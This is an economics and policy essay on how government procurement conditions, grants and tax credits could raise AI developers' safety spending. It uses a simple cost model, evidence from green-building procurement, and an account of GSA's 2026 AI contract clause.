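# Procurement and research subsidies as ways for governments to raise AI developers' spending on safety

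## Why might AI developers spend too little on safety?

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that an AI developer devotes to lowering the risk of harm from its AI systems. It covers tests for dangerous abilities before a model goes on sale, research into making models do what their developers intend, defences against theft and misuse, and monitoring once the system is in use. The developers that matter most here are the companies with the most capable general-purpose systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and a few others. They mostly decide for themselves how much of this work to do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers, found that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of stronger models. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions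 have begun to write some of the practices into law.

A government that wants AI developers to spend more on safety can legislate, and it can also use its budget. It can buy AI only from suppliers that meet a safety requirement, or it can pay for part of the research. Both uses of public money assume that developers would otherwise spend too little. In the economist's sense, a developer underinvests if it chooses not to spend one more dollar on safety work that would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm (the size of the harm times its probability), counting everyone who might suffer it. This can happen without carelessness or bad intent, because the company pays the whole cost of the work and gets only part of the benefit.

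### Harm to others, free findings and the race

If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The developer may face a lawsuit and some bad press, but it loses only a fraction of the total, and it considers only that fraction when it sets its safety budget. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares such harms with pollution and tobacco, and adds that firms tend to spend too little on prevention when the consequences of their decisions take years to appear. The mismatch is worst for the largest accidents. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a disaster ten times the size of its assets costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, argues for public subsidy mainly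 on the grounds that developers keep the rewards of powerful AI while society bears the gravest risks.

Developers may also underinvest in safety research because most of what it produces is knowledge, which competitors can use without paying for it. If a team publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, for example, every competitor benefits. Such benefits to others are called spillovers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two reasons to expect spillovers to reduce safety research. Economists find that spillovers are more common for intangible assets such as algorithms, and basic research requires a large investment before anyone knows whether it will be profitable. It is less clear how much AI safety research is basic in this sense, and the paper claims only a strong suspicion that safety research is undersupplied. A developer could keep its findings secret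 to preserve any advantage they bring, but its rivals would then have to repeat the work or go without.

Developers may also spend too little on safety because they are racing to be first. If the first company to reach some level of capability wins most of the customers, a developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose its lead as well as the money it pays the testers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company trims its testing to ship sooner, the others trim theirs to keep up, and all of them end in roughly the same relative positions with less safety than each would have preferred. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. The same paper separates the effect of racing into parts that come from discounting the future,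 the hazard to others and the contest itself. These reasons overlap, because a race would do less damage if each developer bore the full losses from any accident it caused. Economists need models with several developers to work out how much less.

There is some evidence that AI developers are motivated by a race with their competitors. According to *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, OpenAI's staff reportedly rushed the safety evaluations of its GPT-4o model in 2024 to keep an advantage over competitors. The proposal adds that an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects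 to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself.

These examples are anecdotal, and the general case relies on theory and evidence from other industries. Firms tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects, and the market for AI models plausibly has all of these features. But the *International AI Safety Report* also notes that direct studies of safety investment in AI are lacking. The theory suggests that developers will spend too little on safety, but it provides little basis for estimating the shortfall.

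### What developers spend

To know the size one would want to start from what developers spend now, and here the figures are poor.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and committed to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn 2024), half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work say that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026, gives the share as 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

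The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. The 20% also applied only to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute had grown tenfold by the end of the period, the pledged amount would have been 2% of the new total. OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety generally, which would let it count more compute than the work of a single team.

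*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a second 20% figure from OpenAI. The company said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. This figure measures the overhead of monitoring systems in use, so it can't be compared with a share of research compute.

In the most careful estimate published so far, Anthropic found that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, and about 12% of the compute behind research that AI systems carried out themselves. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that the company calls these figures conservative, because it classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Compute is also an imperfect measure because some safety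 research needs experts more than chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. The figures also cover only one week at one company, which did the counting itself.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Surging revenue, widening losses and a sweeping AI vision*, and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build frontier AI*. Six percent of the half-year figure is about $540 million. If the July week was typical, Anthropic spent less than that on compute for safety research, because the $8.95 billion also covers the chips that serve customers, which Anthropic's 6% leaves out.

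Outsiders have tried to gauge companies' safety efforts by counting staff. For a March 2026 Bloomberg column, which Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%. Three of the companies called the estimate too low but declined to give a better one, and xAI did not answer. Anthropic objected that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. That may well be true, but a search of job titles could not confirm or refute it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at publications instead. A weakness of this method is that companies choose what to publish, and they have more reason to publish safety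 findings than commercially valuable ones.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that developers invest "tens to hundreds of times more" in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Anthropic's 6% is a ratio of about 16 to 1, near the bottom of that range, and Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded company of the group. The claim is therefore believable, but only as a rough order of magnitude, because nobody has settled what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, but there is no standard method yet for classifying the work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes a legal minimum for safety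 compute, avoids this problem by having auditors check only that the company publishes the code and results, not whether a project counts as safety. Its reasoning is that a company will not do valuable capability work in public.

### A model of one developer

Even perfect figures for spending would not settle whether it is too low, which depends on what the next dollar would prevent. A small model makes the comparison explicit. Take a single developer about to release a system. If it spends nothing on safety, the probability of a serious accident is p₀. If it spends s, the probability falls to

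p₀ · e^(−s/k)

where k measures how expensive safety is. Each additional k of spending divides the risk by e, about 2.7, so the first million dollars removes more risk than the hundredth. An accident would cost the developer L in damages, lost business and everything else it would itself feel. The developer chooses s to minimise its spending plus its expected loss:

s + p₀ · L · e^(−s/k)

It keeps spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives (p₀L/k) · e^(−s/k) = 1, and therefore

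s* = k · ln(p₀L/k)

Suppose, purely for illustration and not as estimates for any real company, that p₀ is 10%, k is $100 million and L is $5 billion. Then p₀L/k is 5, so the first dollar of safety spending saves the developer five dollars in expected losses. The developer spends 100 × ln 5, or about $161 million, which leaves a 2% risk of an accident. It stops there because halving the risk again would cost another $69 million and save it only $50 million.

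Suppose the accident would do $50 billion of total harm, nine tenths of it to other people. Replacing L with $50 billion makes the best level of spending 100 × ln 50, or about $391 million, and the remaining risk 0.2%. The extra $230 million would cut society's expected harm from $1 billion to $100 million. The developer doesn't spend it because its own share of that saving would be only $90 million.

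Because the formula is logarithmic, spending rises more slowly than the potential harm. Ten times the harm justifies about two and a half times the spending. If the developer's own loss were under $1 billion, even the first dollar of safety work would save it less than a dollar, so it would spend nothing. A race raises the price of safety. If every dollar of safety work also cost the developer a dollar in expected profit from arriving late, it would spend $92 million and leave a 4% risk. The model omits spillovers because it includes nobody else who could benefit. Counting them would push the socially best level of spending above $391 million.

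The model also leaves out time, which a developer may care about more than money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which a company divides a growing supply of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and safety knowledge accumulates and lowers later risk. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk was lower to begin with. These percentages depend on assumed inputs, as the $161 million does. In both of Gan's cases, though, the accumulated hazard (−ln of the probability of no catastrophe) falls by roughly half, similar to the proportional reductions in the simple formula.

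### What customers already reward

The developer's own loss, L, may be larger than critics of the industry suppose, because customers leave a company whose product embarrasses them and a reputation for safety attracts them. The model allows for this. If the fear of losing customers raised L from $5 billion to $10 billion, the developer would spend $230 million instead of $161 million and cut the remaining risk from 2% to 1%.

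Whether reputation leads developers to spend enough on safety depends on who their customers are and what those customers can see. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, predicts that governments and large businesses will be cautious buyers. Consumers often can't judge the risks, and many of those risks fall on other people. For example, a firm that pays for a coding assistant has good reason to care whether it deletes files, but much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon. No buyer scrutinizes systems that a developer uses only internally.

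A company's incentive to invest in safety also depends on its place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value that its safety work creates further down the chain. The finding about product firms is therefore least reassuring for the companies that train frontier models. They sell some products directly, but much of their safety work has to happen in the model itself.

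### Four tools

If a gap remains, a government has four main ways to narrow it, and each changes a different part of the developer's sum.

A purchase condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract, so the developer earns the profit from the contract only if s reaches the required level. A grant is public money for a stated piece of safety research. It adds to the s in the exponent without adding to the s that the developer pays for, or, if outside researchers do the work, it lowers p₀ or k for any developer that uses their findings. A tax credit reduces a developer's tax bill by a fraction t of its qualifying safety spending, so each dollar of s costs the developer only 1 − t dollars. A penalty is a fine or a liability. If it follows an accident, it raises L; if it punishes a failure to meet a safety requirement, it adds a cost that the developer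 avoids once s reaches the required level.

Grants and tax credits are both research subsidies, and either could displace private money. ARI proposes a tax credit that would repay 25% of qualifying spending. To guard against displacement, only developers that spend more than they did the year before could claim it. But the credit would not be limited to the increase, so a developer that went from $161 million to $200 million could claim $50 million, more than the $39 million it added. A credit on the increase alone would pay it about $10 million. The tax authority would need trustworthy figures for both years, which the public does not have now.

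People who design research funding also distinguish push funding from pull funding. Push funding pays for research in advance, and the funder bears the loss if the research fails. Grants work this way, and tax credits are similar because they reward spending whether or not it achieves anything. Pull funding pays for a result, through a purchase or a prize, and leaves the risk of failure with the developer. A purchase condition is a form of pull funding, so the government doesn't have to choose the right research project, but it does have to recognise the result, which is difficult with AI safety. In the numbers above, a developer that spends nothing avoids an accident 90% of the time, and one that spends $161 million does so 98% of the time. A buyer can hardly tell the two apart by their accident records, so it has to rely on tests, audits or accounts of what the supplier did.

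## When does a purchase condition raise safety spending?

A developer that faces a purchase condition can either meet it and take the contract, or forgo the contract and carry on as before. It will take the contract if the profit exceeds the net cost of compliance, which is its extra safety spending minus the resulting reduction in its expected losses. Suppose at first that the government can see exactly what each developer spends and gives a contract to any developer that spends enough.

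### The threshold

The developer in the earlier example spends $161 million on safety on its own. It still faces a 2% chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $100 million, so its total expected cost is about $261 million. If a government buys only from developers that spend $391 million, the best level for society, the expected loss falls to $10 million but the total rises to $401 million. For the condition to be worth meeting, the contract therefore has to bring in at least $140 million in profit, which takes $1.4 billion in sales at a 10% profit margin.

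The same calculation works for any requirement. If the government asks for d dollars more than the developer would choose to spend, the contract has to earn the developer at least

d − k · (1 − e^(−d/k))

where k is again the measure of how expensive safety is, $100 million in the example. The part after the minus sign is the saving in the developer's own expected losses. When d is small compared with k, the whole expression is close to d²/2k, so a requirement that asks for half as much extra spending needs only about a quarter of the profit. Small steps are cheap because the developer stopped at the point where one more dollar of safety work would have saved it almost a dollar.

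| Required safety spending | Profit the contract must bring | Sales needed at a 10% margin | Remaining risk of an accident | Society's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (developer spends $161m) | – | – | 2.0% | $1,000m |
| $211m | $11m | $107m | 1.2% | $607m |
| $261m | $37m | $368m | 0.7% | $368m |
| $311m | $72m | $723m | 0.4% | $223m |
| $391m | $140m | $1,400m | 0.2% | $100m |

So a government with a modest budget can still improve safety considerably. A requirement of $261 million reduces profit by about a quarter as much as the full requirement does, but it reduces expected harm by 70% as much.

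If the government requires too much, the condition can fail to raise safety spending at all. Suppose a contract is worth $100 million in profit and requires $391 million in safety spending. The developer turns it down and goes on spending $161 million. It would have accepted a requirement of up to about $345 million, but no government knows k or L, so the government has to guess this limit. A requirement also doesn't raise spending by a developer that already meets it, and it gives no developer a reason to exceed it.

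Racing raises the profit a contract must bring in before a developer will meet its safety condition. In the earlier racing example, where delay doubles the price of safety work, the developer would spend $92 million on safety without the contract. The contract has to bring in $409 million in profit before the developer will spend $391 million.

### A purchase or a payment

A $140 million certification-contingent subsidy would have the same effect on the developer's spending, because the developer values the money equally whether it comes as profit on a sale or as a subsidy. The government pays this kind of subsidy only if an auditor confirms that the developer meets a set level of safety.

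With a subsidy, the government pays $140 million and receives only the extra safety, while with a purchase it pays $1.4 billion and also receives $1.4 billion worth of AI services. If it wanted those services anyway, and the condition doesn't raise their price, the extra safety costs the government nothing extra.

However, the government can offer only as much profit as its own demand for AI generates. If its agencies need $700 million of services, a 10% margin yields $70 million in profit, half of what is needed to cover the full requirement. The government could make up the difference by paying 10% above the market price, but that premium would effectively be a subsidy. It could instead order another $700 million of services that nobody needs, but it would then be spending $700 million to provide $70 million in profit.

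### How much the US government buys

In July 2025 the US Defense Department's AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The companies would get the full amounts only if the department exercised all its options under the contracts (Breaking Defense, 2025). Anthropic describes its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes.

At a 10% margin, a full $200 million award yields $20 million in profit. In the worked example, that would be enough to raise safety spending from $161 million to about $232 million and halve the remaining risk. But the company in the example is fairly small. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), although the two companies count revenue differently.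 At those rates, Anthropic took in $200 million about every 26 hours, and OpenAI did so in less than two days.

Anthropic's award was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.15% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. A contract of the same size would be 0.2% of the roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue that EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports for OpenAI. If safety work at such a company costs ten times as much as in the example, and an accident does ten times the damage, every dollar figure in the table rises tenfold. The full requirement would then take $14 billion in sales, about a fifth of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

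The 10% margin is also an assumption, and neither company earns it now. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of −109% for OpenAI in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million for Anthropic, which works out to a margin of about −3%. These averages include the cost of developing future models, which a single government contract would hardly change. The relevant margin is the share of the contract's revenue that the developer keeps after the cost of serving it. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar, the original example needs only $350 million in sales. But a developer that is short of chips has to turn away another customer to serve the government, so it gains only the difference between the two profits, which could be close to zero.

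Civilian agencies at first brought AI developers almost no revenue. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole federal government, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each (GSA, 2025). Within a week it announced Claude at the same price, and in September it added xAI's Grok at $0.42. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated in November 2026 (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI), shows that Google, xAI and Perplexity still charge less than a dollar per agency until early 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have switched to discounts of 50% and 40% on usage, which they bill by the token, a short piece of text.

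Pay-as-you-go pricing could eventually bring developers substantial revenue, but it doesn't guarantee any. OpenAI's new agreement has no minimum order and no spending commitment, according to GSA. These terms suit the agencies but weaken a purchase condition, because the developer has to pay for the safety work before it knows what the government will buy. If the developer thinks the sales have only an even chance of happening, and expects nothing otherwise, the potential profit has to be twice as large as a guaranteed profit to justify the same safety spending.

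### What government custom brings besides revenue

A company that sells its main product for a dollar must want something else in return, possibly future sales. GSA says its AI agreements have made these tools available to roughly 3.5 million federal employees, and people who have built their work around one system are reluctant to switch. GSA also estimates that the agreements have saved about $1.4 billion. If that figure is based on list prices, the suppliers actually gave up much less, because agencies would have bought far less at full price.

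A government contract may also reassure a developer's other customers, and a public quarrel with the government may frighten them. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report on the company's share prospectus. But Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the government's view of it could affect its commercial customers and partners. SpaceX, which does a great deal of government work, told its own investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business. If exclusion from federal contracts on safety grounds cost Anthropic 1% of its commercial sales, it would lose almost $70 million in profit a year, assuming sales at the third-quarter rate and a 10% margin. That is several times the profit it would earn over two years from a $200 million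 defence award.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. In February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's prospectus says these events may cause material losses. But the company's revenue rose by more than 140% from the first quarter to the second, and by about 47% from the second to the third. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but losing federal business and being designated a risk did not cripple the company.

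Fortune (2026) describes a clash over the military's use of Claude. The government was not asking for more safety work, so the episode isn't a clean test of a purchase condition. It does show that a buyer can use its leverage for its own ends, and developers will take that into account. If a company expects the government to drop it over an unrelated dispute, a contract that depends on safety is worth less to the company, which will spend less to qualify.

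Later in the year the government affected Anthropic's business far more through regulation. In June the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled them for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions. Regulatory power is distinct from purchasing power, although a developer that wants to stay on good terms with officials may not separate the two very carefully.

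### Whole models and government editions

Even if the contract is large enough, the developer might satisfy the requirement with a special edition for the government and leave the product that everyone else uses unchanged. Developers already sell to the government separately. GSA's list includes Gemini for Government and Grok for Government Teams, and Anthropic has a set of Claude Gov models. These editions may still share nearly everything with the commercial versions.

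In the example, if extra monitoring and filters for a government edition cost $15 million, the developer will build it for any contract that brings in more than that in profit before the extra cost. Government agencies will be safer, but the general product will still carry a 2% risk of an accident. Since most of the harm falls on other people, most of the problem remains.

A developer can easily meet some requirements in the government's edition of its product alone, for example by adding a filter or a log of user activity. Other measures apply to every edition built on the same underlying model, such as protecting the model's stored parameters from theft or testing it for dangerous abilities. A condition will therefore have a wider effect if it covers how the developer treats the underlying model, including versions used only internally. Such a condition will also cost more to meet, so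 the government will need to offer a larger contract.

### Checking compliance

The calculation so far assumes that the government knows what it is buying. Now suppose that an auditor catches a developer that falls short with probability q, and that a developer that gets caught merely loses the contract. Cheating then costs nothing and wins the contract with probability 1 − q. Compliance wins it for certain but costs $140 million. The developer complies only if the contract brings in at least

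$140 million / q

in profit. An audit that catches half of all cheats doubles the size of the contract that the government needs, from $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion in sales. Mistakes in the other direction matter too. If the auditor also fails one honest developer in ten, the divisor drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and the necessary sales rise to $3.5 billion. In general the divisor is the gap between the two rates of failure. A test that fails safe and unsafe developers equally often gives nobody a reason to comply, however large the contract.

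Spending is easier to audit than safety, but a developer could waste the $391 million or count work toward it that would have been done anyway for commercial reasons. The government could instead reward results that the auditor can measure, but this creates a problem that economists have studied in employment contracts.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

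In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides a single stock of effort between tasks, and the more he works on one, the more burdensome work on the others becomes. Up to a point he doesn't mind working, so he will do that much without a bonus and is willing to divide his time as the employer prefers. Suppose that one task is essential but impossible to measure, and the other is useful and measurable. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable task, the worker moves all his effort there, because effort on the essential task now loses him money, and the result is worthless to the employer. Under these assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker is not risk-averse.

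They use this to explain why commercial buyers often put a bonus for finishing on time into a building contract, while home owners rarely do so when remodelling, though delays make them miserable. They suggest that commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check the quality of the work, and the builder can't meet the deadline by doing a worse job.

At present, only some aspects of AI safety are easy to measure. An auditor can count how often a model refuses dangerous requests from a standard list, or check that a report exists. It is much harder to measure how diligently a company looks for problems nobody has thought of, or how readily it delays a release when a researcher has doubts.

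A stricter test could increase the total risk if the developer can't hire more people. In a variant of the example, half of the developer's initial 10% risk comes from accidents that a standard test can detect in advance, and half from accidents for which no test exists. The developer spends about $80 million on reducing each kind of risk, which lowers each to 1%. The government then adopts a stricter test, which takes $130 million to pass. If the developer hires new people to pass it, the total risk falls from 2% to about 1.4%. If it can't, and instead moves $50 million worth of effort from the other work, the risk from testable accidents falls to 0.4% but the risk from the rest rises to 2.7%. The total risk is then about 3.1%, roughly half as much again as before the stricter test.

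Whether this happens depends on the supply of safety researchers and on how closely the two kinds of work are related. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formulas, rewarding the measurable task is more attractive when doing it also makes the other task easier. Tools that a developer builds to pass a test may well help it find problems that the test doesn't cover. A purchase condition is also less drastic than a bonus for every unit of measured output, because once the developer passes, it has no further reason to move people to the measured work.

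The argument still supports purchase conditions on things that an auditor can verify and that don't compete for the same scarce researchers, such as protection against theft. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put the measurable tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong incentives only in the first. For AI, governments might use contracts to enforce testable requirements and pay separate teams, perhaps outside the companies, to do the open-ended research. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite work by Laffont and Tirole in which concern for quality helps explain why public buyers use cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the supplier's costs and so remove much of the temptation to skimp.

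### Enough suppliers

A government can refuse an unsafe product only if it can do without the product or buy another one. If just one company makes a model that is good enough, officials will be under great pressure to waive their safety condition, and the company knows this.

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can switch AI suppliers. In an announcement quoted by Fortune, the department said that by mid-June 2026 it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, and that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". It could switch because several companies were willing to take its business. If the dispute had been about a safety standard that none of them met, the department would have had nowhere to move the work.

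With more suppliers, the government can more credibly threaten to leave any one of them, but each supplier earns less from complying. If four developers comply and share the government's business equally, each gets a quarter of the profit. Meeting the full requirement in the example costs each developer $140 million, so the government has to offer $560 million in total profit, or $5.6 billion in sales. Awarding a single contract to the best bidder doesn't avoid the problem, because each of four equal bidders has to pay for compliance before it knows whether it will win. The largest number of developers that will comply is the total profit on offer divided by $140 million, rounded down. If the total is $300 million, two will comply and the others will keep selling to everyone else at their old level of safety.

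Price competition makes this worse. Developers that have already paid for the safety work may undercut one another until little profit remains, and a developer that expects this won't pay for the work. The government can prevent this by accepting a higher price, but then the public pays for the safety work.

### When private buyers copy the standard

These limits would matter much less if private customers insisted on the same standard as the government. Suppose federal agencies buy $680 million of services a year from a company with $68 billion in revenue. At ten times the scale of the worked example, $14 billion in sales would have to carry the condition for the company to meet the full requirement, so private customers who provide about a fifth of the remaining revenue would need to adopt the condition. If the government's purchases led them to do so, the total effect on safety spending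 could be large even if the direct effect was small.

The best evidence that this can happen comes from green buildings. LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a voluntary standard run by a nonprofit, the US Green Building Council. In the 2000s, some Californian cities began to require it for new municipal buildings but not for private ones. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) examined whether private developers in those cities then adopted the standard too.

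Simcoe and Toffel collected data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with a green policy were larger, richer and more environmentally minded than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Instead, they matched 26 cities that had a policy with 180 of similar size where people bought about as many Toyota Priuses, their proxy for green tastes. Each year under a policy was associated with 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, close to 30% of the matched cities' average of 7.4 registrations over the eight years. The number of local architects, builders and other professionals with LEED accreditation also grew faster, by 9.2 a year, though this estimate is less certain.

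The effect extended to neighboring cities that had no policy, where private registrations rose by 0.15 a year, or 12% of a much lower average. This helps rule out the possibility that the adopting cities were quietly giving green private projects faster permits.

The results are weaker when Simcoe and Toffel follow each city over time, which removes any fixed difference between cities. The increase in the adopting cities is still positive but no longer statistically significant, while the increase in their neighbours remains significant. Professionals in the neighbouring cities had also begun to seek accreditation faster before the policies took effect. An earlier version of the paper, NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, found that the standard spread nearly twice as fast in cities with a policy. The 2014 figures are safer to use, and they support only a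 moderate effect.

Simcoe and Toffel also tried to find out why private developers followed. The policies had no more effect in greener cities, which suggests that they didn't work through publicity. Small cities didn't gain the most, which suggests that the policies didn't work by making existing suppliers cheaper either. The remaining explanation is that developers didn't want to plan green buildings until local architects knew how to design them, and architects didn't want to train until somebody ordered one. Municipal orders gave the architects a reason to start training.

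AI has a similar problem with auditors. Few firms will build expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities unless customers demand the tests, and customers can't easily demand tests that few firms offer. A purchase condition could create the first steady demand for these tests. I think this is the most promising part of the comparison.

The differences between the two markets suggest that a purchase condition would have less effect on AI developers, and Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result to markets where governments buy little. Public bodies account for 26% of American spending on building maintenance and repair, but less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Private property developers who copied the city could also expect to benefit, because LEED was cheap to adopt and often profitable. The extra design work and paperwork came to roughly $30,000 for a typical project,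 and earlier studies found that certified buildings charged 3% to 5% more in rent.

A business that buys AI benefits more from some safety requirements than from others. If a requirement mainly protects other people and raises the price, the business has a reason to look for a supplier that doesn't meet it. Private buyers are therefore most likely to copy the government's purchase conditions that protect buyers, which developers already have the strongest commercial reasons to meet.

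Copying can also lead the best suppliers to lower their standards. Simcoe and Toffel note that a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable products may lead suppliers to cluster just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better. An AI developer may now win customers by testing more thoroughly than its competitors. If every buyer comes to treat the government's standard as sufficient, the extra testing will no longer attract customers, and the developer may cut back to the minimum.

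## What do governments now require of AI suppliers?

Most of the US government's conditions for buying AI protect the government itself. A developer could meet nearly all of them without making its model less likely to harm anyone else. In the best-known dispute so far, the Defense Department penalised a supplier for keeping two restrictions that the supplier considered necessary for safety.

### Three versions of one clause

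The most detailed terms are in GSAR 552.239-7001, a contract clause from GSA, the agency behind the one-dollar agreements. GSA issued three versions of the clause in 2026.

The first draft came out on March 6. According to an analysis on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, companies in GSA's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place. They would have had to use only American AI and license it to the government for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft also banned refusals based on a supplier's discretionary policies. Developers would have had to switch off any filters, standing instructions and limits on use that blocked an official's request, though they wouldn't have had to retrain their models.

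The ban conflicted with the draft's own requirement that answers be truthful, because developers often make a model refuse in fields where they have found it unreliable. It would also have lowered the return on safety work, because a developer that had paid for good filters could have used them with every customer except the government, while a rival with no filters would have complied at no cost.

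GSA published a revised draft on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft dropped the licence for any lawful purpose. The draft also gave suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a problem before GSA could end a contract for cause. Its duties would still have passed down the whole supply chain to developers with no federal contract of their own, as *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains.

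The current version dates from September 28 and took effect on October 19. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA adopted it as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its normal regulations before it completes a formal rulemaking. It is narrower than the June draft. It applies only if the government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to a later analysis on Mondaq (2026).

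The September version seems to have dropped the ban on refusals. Law firms' summaries don't list it, and a new duty to tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens a contractor's safeguards implies that suppliers have them. But the clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms, where developers normally set out what customers may not do with their models.

### What the clause would make a developer spend

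MeriTalk and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describe most of the remaining duties. The table's last column is a judgement based on what each duty requires, since GSA has published no estimate.

| Duty | What the September version requires | Likely effect on safety investment |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Keep government data apart from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends, and don't train models on it without permission (MeriTalk) | Small |
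| Supply chain | Vet subcontractors, pass duties on to those that handle government data, and disclose changes made to the model for foreign governments (MeriTalk) | Small |
| Incident notice | Report incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours, with daily updates until they are over (Legal 500) | Small |
| Human oversight | Give officials commercially reasonable means to oversee the model, intervene and trace what it did (MeriTalk) | Some, mainly on product features |
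| Government testing | Accept automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chooses (FedScoop) | Possibly large, depending on the tests |

The first two duties cost money, but a developer can meet them by changing how it hosts the government's version. A developer that gets better at keeping intruders away from government data may also get better at protecting its models' parameters, though the clause doesn't require this.

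Incident notices could help buyers who have no other way to tell whether a supplier is careful or just lucky, but GSA narrowed the reporting requirement between June and September. The June draft covered any incident that affected a contractor handling government data. The current version, according to Mondaq, covers only incidents that may affect the data itself. A developer that learns a criminal used its model to break into a hospital doesn't have to report this under the clause.

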